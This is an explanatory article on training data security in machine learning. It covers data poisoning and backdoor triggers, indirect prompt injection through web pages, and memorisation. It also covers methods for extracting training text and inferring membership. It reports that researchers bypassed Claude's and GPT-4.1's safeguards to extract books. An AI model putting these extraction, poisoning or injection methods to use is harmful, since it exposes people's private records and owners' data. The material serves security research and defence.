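# Training data security in machine learning: protecting sensitive data and stopping attacks that work through data

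## How training data shapes a model, and what an attacker can gain from it

Training data security is the practice of protecting the examples from which a machine learning model gets its behaviour. Engineers collect these examples and run a procedure that finds numbers to fit them, instead of writing the program's rules themselves. Spam filters, credit scoring and chatbots all work this way. Training data security aims to keep sensitive records from leaking out of the stored dataset or the finished model, and to stop attackers from altering the examples, which can change the model. Some security specialists consider data the most important thing to protect in a machine learning system.

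### How training works

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. For example, microgpt, a very small language model by AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, predicts the next letter of a name from the letters so far. According to the teaching page *MicroGPT and Interactive Walkthrough*, it has 4,192 parameters, and Karpathy trained it on 32,033 first names.

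Training repeats one cycle. The program takes a name from the dataset, say "emma", and runs the model on its opening letters. For each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next letter. A loss function then turns the error into a single number. For language models this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer:

L(θ) = −log p(correct next letter | letters so far; θ)

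Here θ stands for all the parameters together. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 26 letters and an end-of-name marker gives the correct letter 1/27, which is a loss of about 3.3. If it gave the correct letter a probability of one half, the loss would be about 0.7. Next the program computes the gradient, ∇L, which records for each parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. It moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction:

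θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The number η sets the size of the step. Then the program takes the next name. Large systems average the gradient over many examples and calculate the step in more complex ways, but they repeat the same cycle.

A training example affects the model only by changing its parameters, and both security problems start there. Anyone who can add an example can choose one that changes the parameters in a way they want, and the changes made by private records remain in the parameters after training.

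Once training ends, the model usually no longer needs the dataset. The microgpt page, for example, loads the weights into the visitor's browser and generates new names from them. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) point to an exception, the nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a new case by comparing it with stored examples. A hospital that used this method would have to keep patient records on its production servers, which McGraw and colleagues think is probably a bad idea.

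### One dataset, from collection to logging

In a February 2022 column in *Expert Insights*, Gary McGraw, a software security specialist and co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), gives the example of a bank that wants to predict whether loan applicants will repay. Its data warehouse holds past applications, with salary, employment, race and gender, along with business secrets such as the return on each loan. Applicants supplied some of this data and branch staff entered it. Database administrators look after it, and data scientists select the fields that the model will use. In an October column in the same publication, McGraw writes that security staff should treat the line between the data's owner and the data scientist as a significant trust boundary, because the data scientist often does not need to see the raw records.

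The next step is to add the labels, which are the correct answers that the model is trained to produce. The bank can take them from its own records, which already show who repaid. Where no such record exists, people have to write the labels, and those people may work for a contractor.

In McGraw's example, the bank trains a simple predictor inside the warehouse. If it also wanted the system to read applicants' letters, it could start from a language model that another company had already pretrained. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training and usually uses text from the web, so the bank's system would then depend on a great deal of other people's data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. Dark Reading (2024), reporting on a BIML study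 of language models, wrote that developers typically evaluate their data only shallowly because there is too much of it, and that users seldom know how a provider collected or cleaned it.

The developer then turns this base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Vassilev and colleagues use as their example, people wrote ideal answers for the model to imitate. Others compared pairs of answers, and a second model learned from these comparisons to score new answers. After post-training, the bank fine-tunes the model by training it further on its own loan files. If the bank rents a training service to do this, the files also pass through the provider's machines.

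Deployment creates another route to sensitive data. In McGraw's example, hundreds of bank branches use a model that runs in the cloud. Each query contains a new applicant's details, in the same form as the training records, and someone will probably log it. McGraw and colleagues recommend logging to help notice leaks, but warn that logging everything can create a big privacy risk. If the bank later retrains the model on the logs, those details become training data, with the same risks as the original records.

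### Why locking the database is not enough

Unlike a trained model, an older loan program uses a lending rule that a programmer wrote by hand. The customer records are stored in a database, and an administrator can block everyone who works on the code from accessing it. Changing one customer's salary may change that customer's result, but not the rule. A thief who copies the program learns the rule but nothing about the customers.

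Machine learning weakens both separations. McGraw (2022), in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, uses triangles to show how it differs from ordinary programming. An ordinary program specifies *how* to find a triangle, by looking for three intersecting line segments. A machine learning engineer supplies the *what*, a collection of triangles, and hopes that training finds a reasonable method. Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* describes the dataset and the outline of the network as source code, which training compiles into the finished network. Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), notes on one of Karpathy's lectures, goes further and describes the people who label data as the programmers. For security, this means that an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the system's logic, as the US National Security Agency and its partners warn in *AI Data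 Security* (2025).

Tampering is harder to spot in training data than in source code, which helps the attacker. A reviewer can read a changed line of code and work out what it does, but one changed loan record among millions looks like any other, and its effect spreads across the model's parameters. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that tampering may be harder to deal with in AI than in ordinary software, mainly because security tools can flag a modification to code, whereas poisoned examples become part of what the model has learned.

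How much training data a model leaks has to be measured. Even at 64 bits each, microgpt's 4,192 parameters come to about eight bits per training name, which is less than two letters, so the model cannot be storing the whole list. It holds patterns common to many names, and perhaps a few names in full. Far larger models do retain some training examples word for word, which researchers call memorisation. McGraw's claim in the October column that a model built from sensitive data contains sensitive information "by definition" therefore seems too strong.

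### Confidentiality and integrity

Information security has standard names for what the bank could lose, and Banerjee and Aarne apply them to AI. Confidentiality means that sensitive information stays secret, so only people with permission can find out what the training records contain. Integrity means that data stays authentic and uncorrupted, so the model trains on the examples the developer intended. The usual third term is availability, which means that a system keeps running when people need it.

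Both definitions cover more for training data than they would for an ordinary file. Vassilev and colleagues note that cryptographic methods can keep data hidden throughout training, but that people who query the finished model may still be able to extract information about the data. For integrity, a digital signature can prove that nobody has changed a dataset since its publisher signed it, but not that a web page in the dataset was trustworthy when the publisher collected it.

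### What the attacker has to start with

*Adversarial Machine Learning* is the March 2025 edition of AI 100-2, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Three of the goals match the standard set: availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise, which is the field's usual term for a breach of confidentiality. For generative systems, which produce text or images, they add misuse enablement, meaning attempts to get round the restrictions an owner has put on a model.

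An attacker's capabilities matter most for training data because they determine who can attack at all. Four common starting points fit into the taxonomy as follows.

| What the attacker has | Capability in the NIST taxonomy | Attacks this allows |
|---|---|---|
| An account that can send queries | Query access | Recovering training examples; testing whether a record was in the training data; copying the model |
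| A copy of the weights | Full or partial knowledge of the model; model control if the attacker can alter it | The same privacy attacks with more to work from; passing on a sabotaged model |
| The ability to publish web pages | Training data control, if a developer collects the page; resource control, if a deployed system reads it | Data poisoning; indirect prompt injection |
| A place inside a supplier | Control of training data, model or source code | Data poisoning, model poisoning, changes to the training code |

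Query access is the easiest kind of access for an attacker to get. Black-box attacks need little or no knowledge of the system, and Vassilev and colleagues call them the most practical because they go through the same interface as normal use. White-box attacks assume full knowledge, including the training data and the model's architecture. Researchers study them largely to test defences against the worst case. Someone who downloads openly released weights falls in between, since they know the parameters but may not know the training data.

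Someone who publishes web pages can attack a model during training or during use. If a developer collects a page for training, its text can poison the model, changing it through its training data. If a finished assistant opens the page while doing a task, instructions hidden in the text may divert it without changing its parameters, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this attack to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

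Insiders at a supplier can often do more. In the bank's case, a dishonest labeller could mark one group's defaulted loans as repaid. Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning by its purpose. Availability poisoning degrades the model in general. Targeted poisoning changes the result for a few chosen cases. Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase in the application. Among the attacks on predictive systems in the literature, only backdoors require an attacker to control both the training data, to plant the trigger, and the later input, to present it. An attacker who cannot change the labels can still use "clean-label" poisoning, which works through correctly labelled examples.

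### The claim that data comes first

BIML's risk analysis of January 2020 is an early, explicit statement of the view that data is the main security problem in machine learning. McGraw and colleagues identified 78 risks across nine components of a generic system, from raw data to outputs. They went "out on a limb", in their words, and declared data the most important aspect of securing such a system. They thought the learning algorithm carried far less risk.

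In that passage, "data" covers more than training data, since McGraw and colleagues expressly include model parameters, test inputs and operational data. They rank adversarial examples first among their top ten risks, although they suspected that the topic was getting more than its share of attention. These are inputs with small changes that make a finished model err. Data poisoning ranks second and data confidentiality fifth. Their taxonomy has six classes of attack: manipulation and extraction of the training data, of the inputs and of the model, so only two of the six concern training data.

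McGraw later put numbers on the claim, and they weaken the narrow reading further. The February 2022 column attributes 60% of machine learning risk to data, then adds that even this estimate did not account for how much data a system exposes in use. By October, McGraw was attributing about nine-tenths of the 60% to operational data exposure and one-tenth to training data exposure, which puts training data exposure at roughly 6% of all machine learning risk. That figure is weak evidence, because McGraw called it a rough estimate and gave no method, and it has little bearing on poisoning because the split concerns exposure. McGraw had also disclosed an advisory role at Protopia AI, which works on protecting operational queries.

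BIML still holds a version of the view. Its *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) recommends "cleaning up our WHAT piles" (the piles of examples in McGraw's triangle comparison), and McGraw gave the same advice in a November 2026 talk of the same title. Both also describe security as an emergent property of a whole system, so neither claims that clean data would be enough.

Some serious attacks, such as stealing a model's weights, do not need the training data. RAND, a US research organisation, argues in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief who has the weights can abuse the model almost without restraint. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, counts 38 attack vectors in the RAND report. They include unpatched software, flaws that have no patch yet and stolen credentials, all standard tools of network intruders. Weights are data under BIML's broad definition,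 so their theft supports the claim, but it is a counterexample if "data" means training examples. Another RAND report lists 44 vectors for stealing algorithmic insights, a developer's private knowledge of how to build better models, which are hard to count as data even under the broad definition.

Ordinary software flaws are even harder to fit into these schemes. Vassilev and colleagues point out that AI is software and inherits weaknesses such as dependence on other people's code, but they leave conventional cyberattacks to conventional taxonomies. BIML's results page likewise describes its 2019 attack taxonomy as covering attacks on the algorithms, as opposed to attacks on software frameworks or hardware. Because both schemes leave out many of the attacks that don't involve data, counting their entries cannot settle whether data matters most. A fair test has to define "data" narrowly, as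 the examples from which training computes the parameters, and compare attacks on and through those examples with what an intruder could do without touching them.

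## How models memorise training data and how it can be extracted

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) defines a training example as memorised if someone could reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. Extraction is narrower because the example has to appear in the model's output. A model that outputs a long and unusual passage from its training data must have stored it in its parameters, since the passage could not have come from anywhere else. A failed attempt at extraction doesn't rule out memorisation, because another prompt might have worked.

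### Why models store some text word for word

Each training step raises the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. For most text, learning general patterns such as grammar and common phrases is enough to do this, but no such pattern predicts a stranger's phone number. A model that has learned only the format of phone numbers can at best give each digit a probability of one tenth, so a ten-digit number gets a probability of one in ten billion, which is a loss of about 23. The loss can fall further only if the parameters store that particular number. If the trained model then produces the number 1% of the time, that is 100 million times as often as guessing would.

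Like microgpt, a large model cannot store all its training text. Experiments with random bit strings, which contain no patterns to learn, suggest that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store less than 4 gigabytes, while 500 billion tokens of training text take up roughly 2,000 gigabytes.

How often a text is repeated in the training data strongly affects whether a model memorises it. To measure this effect, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained language models from scratch and planted texts in the training data, including book passages, made-up biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so they could attribute differences in recall to the number of copies. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.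 Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the whole dataset. For example, models memorise a password that appears once in a small dataset better than the same password in a large one. In a second experiment, the researchers planted the texts at different phases of training and found that models can forget sensitive data that stops appearing in training. Commercial models train on far more text (15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3), so the exact numbers may not apply to them.

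A model can lower its loss on a rare record only by memorising it, but it has few chances to do so during training. Researchers call a string "k-eidetic memorised" if someone can extract it and it appears in at most k training examples. A lower k is more worrying. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) tested 1,000 sequences that each appeared exactly once in the training data of GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They gave the model the first half of each sequence, generated 20 continuations and picked the most probable. With their best settings, this recovered the second half exactly in 50.7% of cases. One appearance can therefore be enough for a model to memorise a sequence, although near-copies may have existed elsewhere in the data. The sequences also came from a benchmark built for an extraction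 contest, so this figure is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary text.

Larger models memorise more of their training data. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia, a family of open models, on emails from the energy company Enron in its training data. The model with 1 billion parameters completed 0.76% of the emails word for word, compared with 1.3% for the model with 2.8 billion and 3.07% for the model with 12 billion.

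Developers sometimes run through a dataset several times, and a second pass works much like a second copy of every record. Fine-tuning often combines several passes with a small dataset. If the *Hubble* result carries over to fine-tuning, a single loan file in the bank's fine-tuning data should be at more risk than the same file on the web, although Wei and colleagues note that memorisation works differently in fine-tuning and pretraining. According to *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), a small subset of the fine-tuning examples accounts for a disproportionate share of what the model memorises.

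How often data appears only partly explains whether a model memorises it. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) looked at personal details in document headers, which were among the most frequent tokens in one dataset but had nothing to do with the task. The models memorised them only when each training step was about ten times larger than usual.

### Three ways to measure extraction

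The most common test, called discoverable extraction, assumes the attacker already knows part of the text. Researchers split a training example into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens (about 38 words) each. They prompt the model with the prefix and check whether it continues with the exact suffix. They normally use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each example gives a single yes or no. A real attacker might get such a prefix from a leaked or partly redacted document.

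In the second test, the attacker starts without any training text, generates a lot of output, and then has to work out which parts are training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes the known-prefix test as a loose upper bound on what an adversary could recover, and this second kind of attack as a loose lower bound.

The upper bound is unreliable if it depends on greedy decoding. AIhub's *Rethinking LLM memorization* (2024) calls the known-prefix definition very permissive and easy to evade, and one changed word is enough to turn a success into a failure. Most chatbots also choose randomly among the likely tokens, so a user can repeat a prompt and get a different answer.

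Probabilistic extraction, the measure that Hayes and colleagues introduced, takes this into account. It asks how likely the text is to appear at least once in n samples. The probability p of getting the whole suffix in one sample is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.95, p is about 7.7%. The chance that the suffix is missing from one sample is 1 − p, and the chance that it is missing from all n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. So:

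P(at least once in n samples) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model produces a customer's record with a probability of 1% per sample. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, 0.99ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 300 samples. After 100 samples the chance is 63%. An attacker looking for a credit card number can check each candidate elsewhere, so one hit among 300 may be all they need. Researchers who have the true text can run the model over it once and calculate these chances from the token probabilities, without generating any samples.

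One example in the paper shows how greedy decoding can miss memorised text. The largest Pythia model ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row. At the next position it ranked the correct token second, so greedy decoding chose the wrong one and never returned to the original text. Had it chosen the correct token there, every remaining correct token would have ranked first. Random sampling produced the full suffix with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six tries.

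### Early extractions from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed that extraction works without a known prefix. They generated 600,000 samples from OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 in three sets. One set started from an empty prompt, one used more random sampling at the start, and one began with short snippets of web text. They ranked each set in six ways and took 100 promising samples from each ranking, which gave 1,800 candidates. Web searches and OpenAI's checks against the training data confirmed that 604 candidates contained memorised text.

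Most of this was material such as news, log files and software licences. But 46 samples named individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. Because the search selected the most promising candidates, the rate of 604 out of 1,800 measures how well the search worked, not how much GPT-2 had memorised.

Ranking the generated samples by how likely they were to be memorised was the difficult part. Choosing the text to which GPT-2 assigned the highest probability worked badly, because repeated phrases and the numbers from 1 to 100 are also very probable. In the set generated from an empty prompt, only 9 of the 100 samples chosen this way were memorised. Carlini and colleagues did better by looking for text that GPT-2 predicted easily but zlib, an ordinary compression program, could not compress well. In the set that began with web text,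 67 of the 100 samples found with this method were memorised.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, replaced the manual checks with an automatic search for model output in a large collection of web text. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They recovered 165,628 different 50-token strings from GPT-2, although memorised text made up 0.135% of its output. For OPT, a Meta model of similar size, the share was 0.031%.

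Nasr and colleagues found an unusual prompt that made ChatGPT stop writing like a chatbot and emit training data at about 150 times the normal rate. ChatGPT had at first seemed much safer because a chatbot answers a prompt instead of continuing it. Post-training had made the memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it.

### How much greedy decoding misses

Repeated sampling extracts much more memorised text than greedy decoding. Hayes and colleagues tested both on 10,000 Enron emails, using 50 tokens from each as the prompt and 50 as the target. Greedy decoding recovered 1.3% of the targets from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, but with enough samples the figure rose to 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, it rose from 3.07% to 16.07%.

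Greedy decoding can overstate the risk from an attacker who can query the model only a few times. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 17 samples per email before the share of emails with at least a 50% chance of appearing matched the share extracted by greedy decoding. For a 99.9% chance, it took more than 169. Limiting queries therefore gives some protection. The choice of measure can also change which model looks safer, as the 1-billion-parameter Pythia leaked more than GPT-Neo under greedy decoding but less under repeated sampling.

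In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri (2026) counted the sequences a model had nearly memorised as well as those it had fully memorised. They tested the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on the last ten tokens of 7,000 sequences from seven parts of its training data. At each position, they gave the model the correct text so far and checked whether it ranked the correct token first. It did so at all ten positions for 10.5% of the sequences and missed one or two tokens for another 18.7%. Full memorisation was more common in computer code, at more than 40% of the GitHub sequences.

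They then tried to recover the near misses. Their method compares the target model with a much smaller one, which memorises less, and favours tokens to which the target gives an unusually high probability. This is a form of membership inference, the subject of the next section, applied to one token at a time. On average, it recovered about 5% to 9% of the sequences with one wrong token, depending on the size of the model, and less than 1% of those with two. It also missed about an eighth of the sequences that greedy decoding gets right, so an attacker would want to use both methods. It also needs token probabilities, which a provider can withhold. For now, near misses seem to add modestly to the risk.

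### Memorised or just predictable?

A ten-token ending is short enough that a good model may predict it without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that this problem undermines a good deal of research. In their view, reproducing a training text is evidence of memorisation only if the model gives that text a higher probability than similar text that was not in its training data.

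If a user pastes in a passage and asks the model to repeat it, the model will reproduce it perfectly, whether or not it was in the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues published a more serious test in 2024. It searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a quotation, and counts the quotation as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the quotation. Cooper and colleagues found short enough prompts on Llama 2 for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. The model could not have memorised Brunson's words, so passing the test does not show that it memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

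One test for memorisation compares training texts with control texts, which resemble them as closely as possible but were not in the training data. Researchers score both groups in the same way and use the control scores to set a threshold. With 999 controls and a false positive rate of 1%, for example, a text counts as memorised only if it scores higher than the tenth-highest-scoring control.

Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters and public training data. They compared 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in the training data with 5,000 from articles dated after training, using 50-token prompts for both groups.

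| Length of the ending | Training passages reproduced exactly | False positive rate from the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent memorisation at ten tokens is therefore no more than the model achieves on unseen text. The only apparent false positive at 50 tokens turned out to be text the model had seen. Longer endings also give more evidence when the test uses probabilities instead of a yes-or-no result. At a false positive rate of about 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues could classify 2.64% of the 50-token endings as memorised, compared with 1.06% of the ten-token ones.

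This weakens some of the results above more than others. The 10.5% that Chen and Shokri report probably includes some lucky guesses, but the Wikipedia figures can't be used to estimate how many, because the model and the texts were different. Their recovery method is less affected. On one model it recovered 6.0% of the 50-token endings with one wrong token, close to its 6.6% for ten-token endings. Hayes and colleagues did run a comparison, using emails from a 2007 spam collection that Pythia had not been trained on. With 500,000 samples per email, 0.3% of the spam had at least a 90% chance of appearing, against 4.4% of the Enron emails. The difference is clear, but spam is not a very close match for office email.

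Liu and colleagues (2025) and Morris and colleagues (2025), by contrast, argue that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation, because models can complete text that was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that the supposedly unseen text may have had near-copies in the data, and that failures of one method do not discredit a properly calibrated result from another. This seems right, since a good comparison with text the model did not train on accounts for lucky guesses. But good controls are hard to find. For example, a test on Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories cannot use new ones by him as controls, and outsiders rarely know exactly what a commercial model trained on.

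### Famous books

Books produce the most dramatic results. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on four books from its training data, using a later book by the same author as a control for each. Measured against these controls, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

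Much of this memorised text would never appear in practice. The controls scored so low that a passage could count as memorised with a probability of only 10⁻²¹. A 95% chance of seeing such a passage would require about 3 × 10²¹ samples, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose counting text as "extractably memorised" only if it scores higher than the controls and is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of queries. With 100,000 queries, the memorised share of *The Da Vinci Code* falls from 68.5% to 12.3%, or 18.7% if a few tokens may differ. The lower figures matter more for security, at least against an attacker who can only send queries.

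Commercial chatbots have reproduced books too. In August and September 2025, researchers tried to extract thirteen books from four of them, supplying only a short opening passage from each book. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered the following:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
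| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 to start the extraction, but not those of the other two models. As a control, they tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and got nothing.

The table cannot be used to rank the models, because the settings differed between them and each figure comes from a single run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may have memorised more than that. The results also varied widely between books. Extraction recovered just 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok 3, and none of *The Duchess War* from any of the models. Most of the thirteen books were chosen because Llama 3.1 had memorised them heavily, so the results apply to very famous text. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

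### Personal data

Unlike *Harry Potter*, a customer's record is short and probably appears only a few times in the training data, and parts of it may be easy to guess. There is less evidence on such data, and for pretraining it mostly points to low extraction rates.

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the mGPT family of models on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. They gave each model the 100 tokens that came before the address or number in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

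Even these figures look too high, because the prompt often contained much of the answer. A person's name may appear just before an email address made up of that name, or a fax number just before a phone number that differs by one digit. Luo and colleagues found that, for email addresses, the prompt contained an average of 90% of the answer when the model succeeded and 50% when it failed. When they kept only the cases with less than half of the answer in the prompt, the success rate fell almost to zero.

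They also asked for personal data without giving any hints, using requests such as "Please list some personal email addresses". Over about 328 million tokens of output, fewer than 0.3% of the email addresses and phone numbers the 13-billion-parameter model produced were real, and many of the addresses were generic ones beginning with "info@" or "service@".

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier research overestimated the privacy risk. They make a good case for the models they tested, but their main test has two gaps. It used greedy decoding, which on the Enron emails found only a fraction of what repeated sampling found. It also excluded cases with strong hints, and with them any addresses that the model had memorised but could also have guessed. The study did not cover fine-tuning.

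Personal data can still leak when it is repeated in a fixed format. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 5,000 times with an empty email header. The replies contained on average 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. The prompt contained no names that could have revealed the addresses, although the model could have guessed some from the company's address format. Repetition is a likely reason for the difference from the mGPT results, since the same addresses recur in the headers of many Enron emails. Hayes and colleagues likewise found that phone numbers were easier to extract the more often they appeared in the training data. Such tests need to check the output against the training data, because a model asked to continue "please send an email to" will almost always write something that looks like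 an address.

Fine-tuning on private records matters most to a company like the bank, and the results for it are mixed. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) used LLaDA, a model that fills in gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. The researchers fine-tuned it on the Enron emails and then trained it further to follow general instructions. Most of the personal data they could extract before the second round of training was still extractable afterwards. Extraction seemed to drop more for email addresses than for short strings of digits, perhaps because ordinary text overwrites the addresses more easily.

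However, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* found that fine-tuning did not consistently increase how much personal data could be extracted from models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. These larger models already revealed more than small ones before any fine-tuning. Extraction rates also differed between the seven languages in the study, even when the models trained on the same data. A company therefore cannot infer its own risk from a published figure, but it can measure that risk by leaving a random set of its records out of training and comparing them with the records it trained on. This gives it better controls than outside researchers usually have.

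## How an attacker can infer who was in the training data

An attacker can learn something private from a model without recovering any of its training text. Suppose a clinic for sexually transmitted infections trains a model only on its own patients. Anyone who can tell that a person's record was in the training data knows that the person was a patient there. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, give a similar example of a medical study, where taking part can indicate that someone has the disease. Membership inference means testing whether a particular record was in the training data. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) traces it to a 2008 paper by Homer and colleagues on genetic data.

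The attacker needs to have the record already, or a good copy of it, and learns only whether the model trained on it. How much that matters depends on what the records in the training data have in common. Being in a web-scale pretraining dataset reveals little about a person, but being in a bank's file of defaulted loans reveals that they defaulted on a loan. The same test has legitimate uses. An author can use it to look for signs that a developer trained on their book, and a company can use it to find out how exposed its own records are.

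### From a loss to a likelihood ratio

In the simplest attack, the attacker computes the model's loss on a record and labels the record a member of the training data if the loss is low. This works badly because some texts are easier to predict than others. A standard cover letter has a low loss even if the model did not train on it, and an unusual medical history may still have a high loss after training. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out that such attacks cannot reliably tell easy-to-predict non-members from hard-to-predict members.

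A better attack asks whether the loss is low *for that record*. To find out, the attacker trains reference models (also called shadow models), which resemble the target but have known training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, built the best-known version, the Likelihood Ratio Attack or LiRA. Some of its reference models train on the record and some do not. The attacker computes the loss of every reference model on the record and fits a bell curve to each group. The target model's own loss, ℓ, then goes into a ratio:

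Λ = N(ℓ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(ℓ; μ_out, σ_out²)

N is the height of the bell curve at ℓ, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker calls the record a member.

Suppose models trained on an applicant's letter to the bank have an average loss of 2.6 on it, models not trained on it have an average loss of 3.0, and the standard deviation is 0.2 in both groups. If the bank's model has a loss of 2.5 on the letter, Λ is about 20, which means this loss is about 20 times as likely if the letter was in the training data than if it wasn't. The same loss would be no evidence for a formulaic letter on which every model has a loss of about 2.5, whether or not it trained on the letter.

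The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics, implies that no other test based on the same score catches more members at a given false positive rate. This holds only if the two curves are accurate, and in practice the attacker has to estimate them. A version of LiRA that needs less compute uses only models that did not train on the record and estimates how often they would have a loss this low. In the example, the estimate is about 0.6%.

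### What counts as success

Early studies mostly reported accuracy, the share of correct guesses on a test set that was half members and half non-members. An attack that identifies 2% of members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else has an accuracy of only 50.5%, even though the people in that 2% have lost their privacy completely. Another attack might be right 60% of the time without identifying anyone with certainty. Carlini and colleagues therefore argued for reporting the true positive rate (the share of members the attack catches) at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Most earlier attacks did poorly on this measure, and LiRA did about ten times better.

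Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if members are rare. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidates, of whom 1% are members, and an attack with a true positive rate of 10% at a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members. Only 10 of the 109 flagged people, about 9%, were in the training data. In general, if π is the share of candidates who are members, the share of flagged records that are right (the precision) is:

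precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

If half the candidates were members, the same attack would be right about 91% of the time. An attacker with good reason to suspect that someone attended the clinic is therefore much more dangerous than one who screens a whole city.

Jebreel and Sánchez retested LiRA on image and purchase classifiers, with at most 10% of the tested records coming from the training data. They did not let the attacker tune the threshold on the target's own training data, and they used standard techniques against overfitting, as a competent developer would. LiRA's precision often fell from near perfect to much lower levels. At very low false positive rates, the set of flagged records changed a lot when they retrained the model with different random settings, so a single run of the attack does not give a company a reliable list of its exposed customers.

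Many papers summarise an attack by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, object to both AUC and accuracy. They compare four earlier studies and argue that differences between test sets can inflate both measures, and that an attack can score well even if most of the records it flags are false alarms. In their example, an attack with an AUC of 0.7 and a true positive rate of 20% at a false positive rate of 1% might be useless in practice. This is a reasonable concern when members are rare, since only about 17% of the records flagged would be members if 1% of those tested were, but the share rises to 95% if half of those tested were members.

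The recommendation to report true positive rates at false positive rates of 1% or less is sensible. The combined score proposed as a new benchmark is less convincing because it averages over members and non-members together, so it cannot show how well an attack separates them.

### Attacks on pretrained models

Some of the most impressive results on large pretrained models came from flawed test sets. Outsiders rarely know what a developer trained on, so researchers used old web pages as members and pages from after the model's training as non-members. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists several such benchmarks, including WikiMIA, where the members are Wikipedia text from before 2017 and the non-members are from after 2023. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that a program with no access to the model can do well on such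 a test by working out whether a text is old or new. For example, it can classify a page as new if the page gives the score of the 2022 World Cup final.

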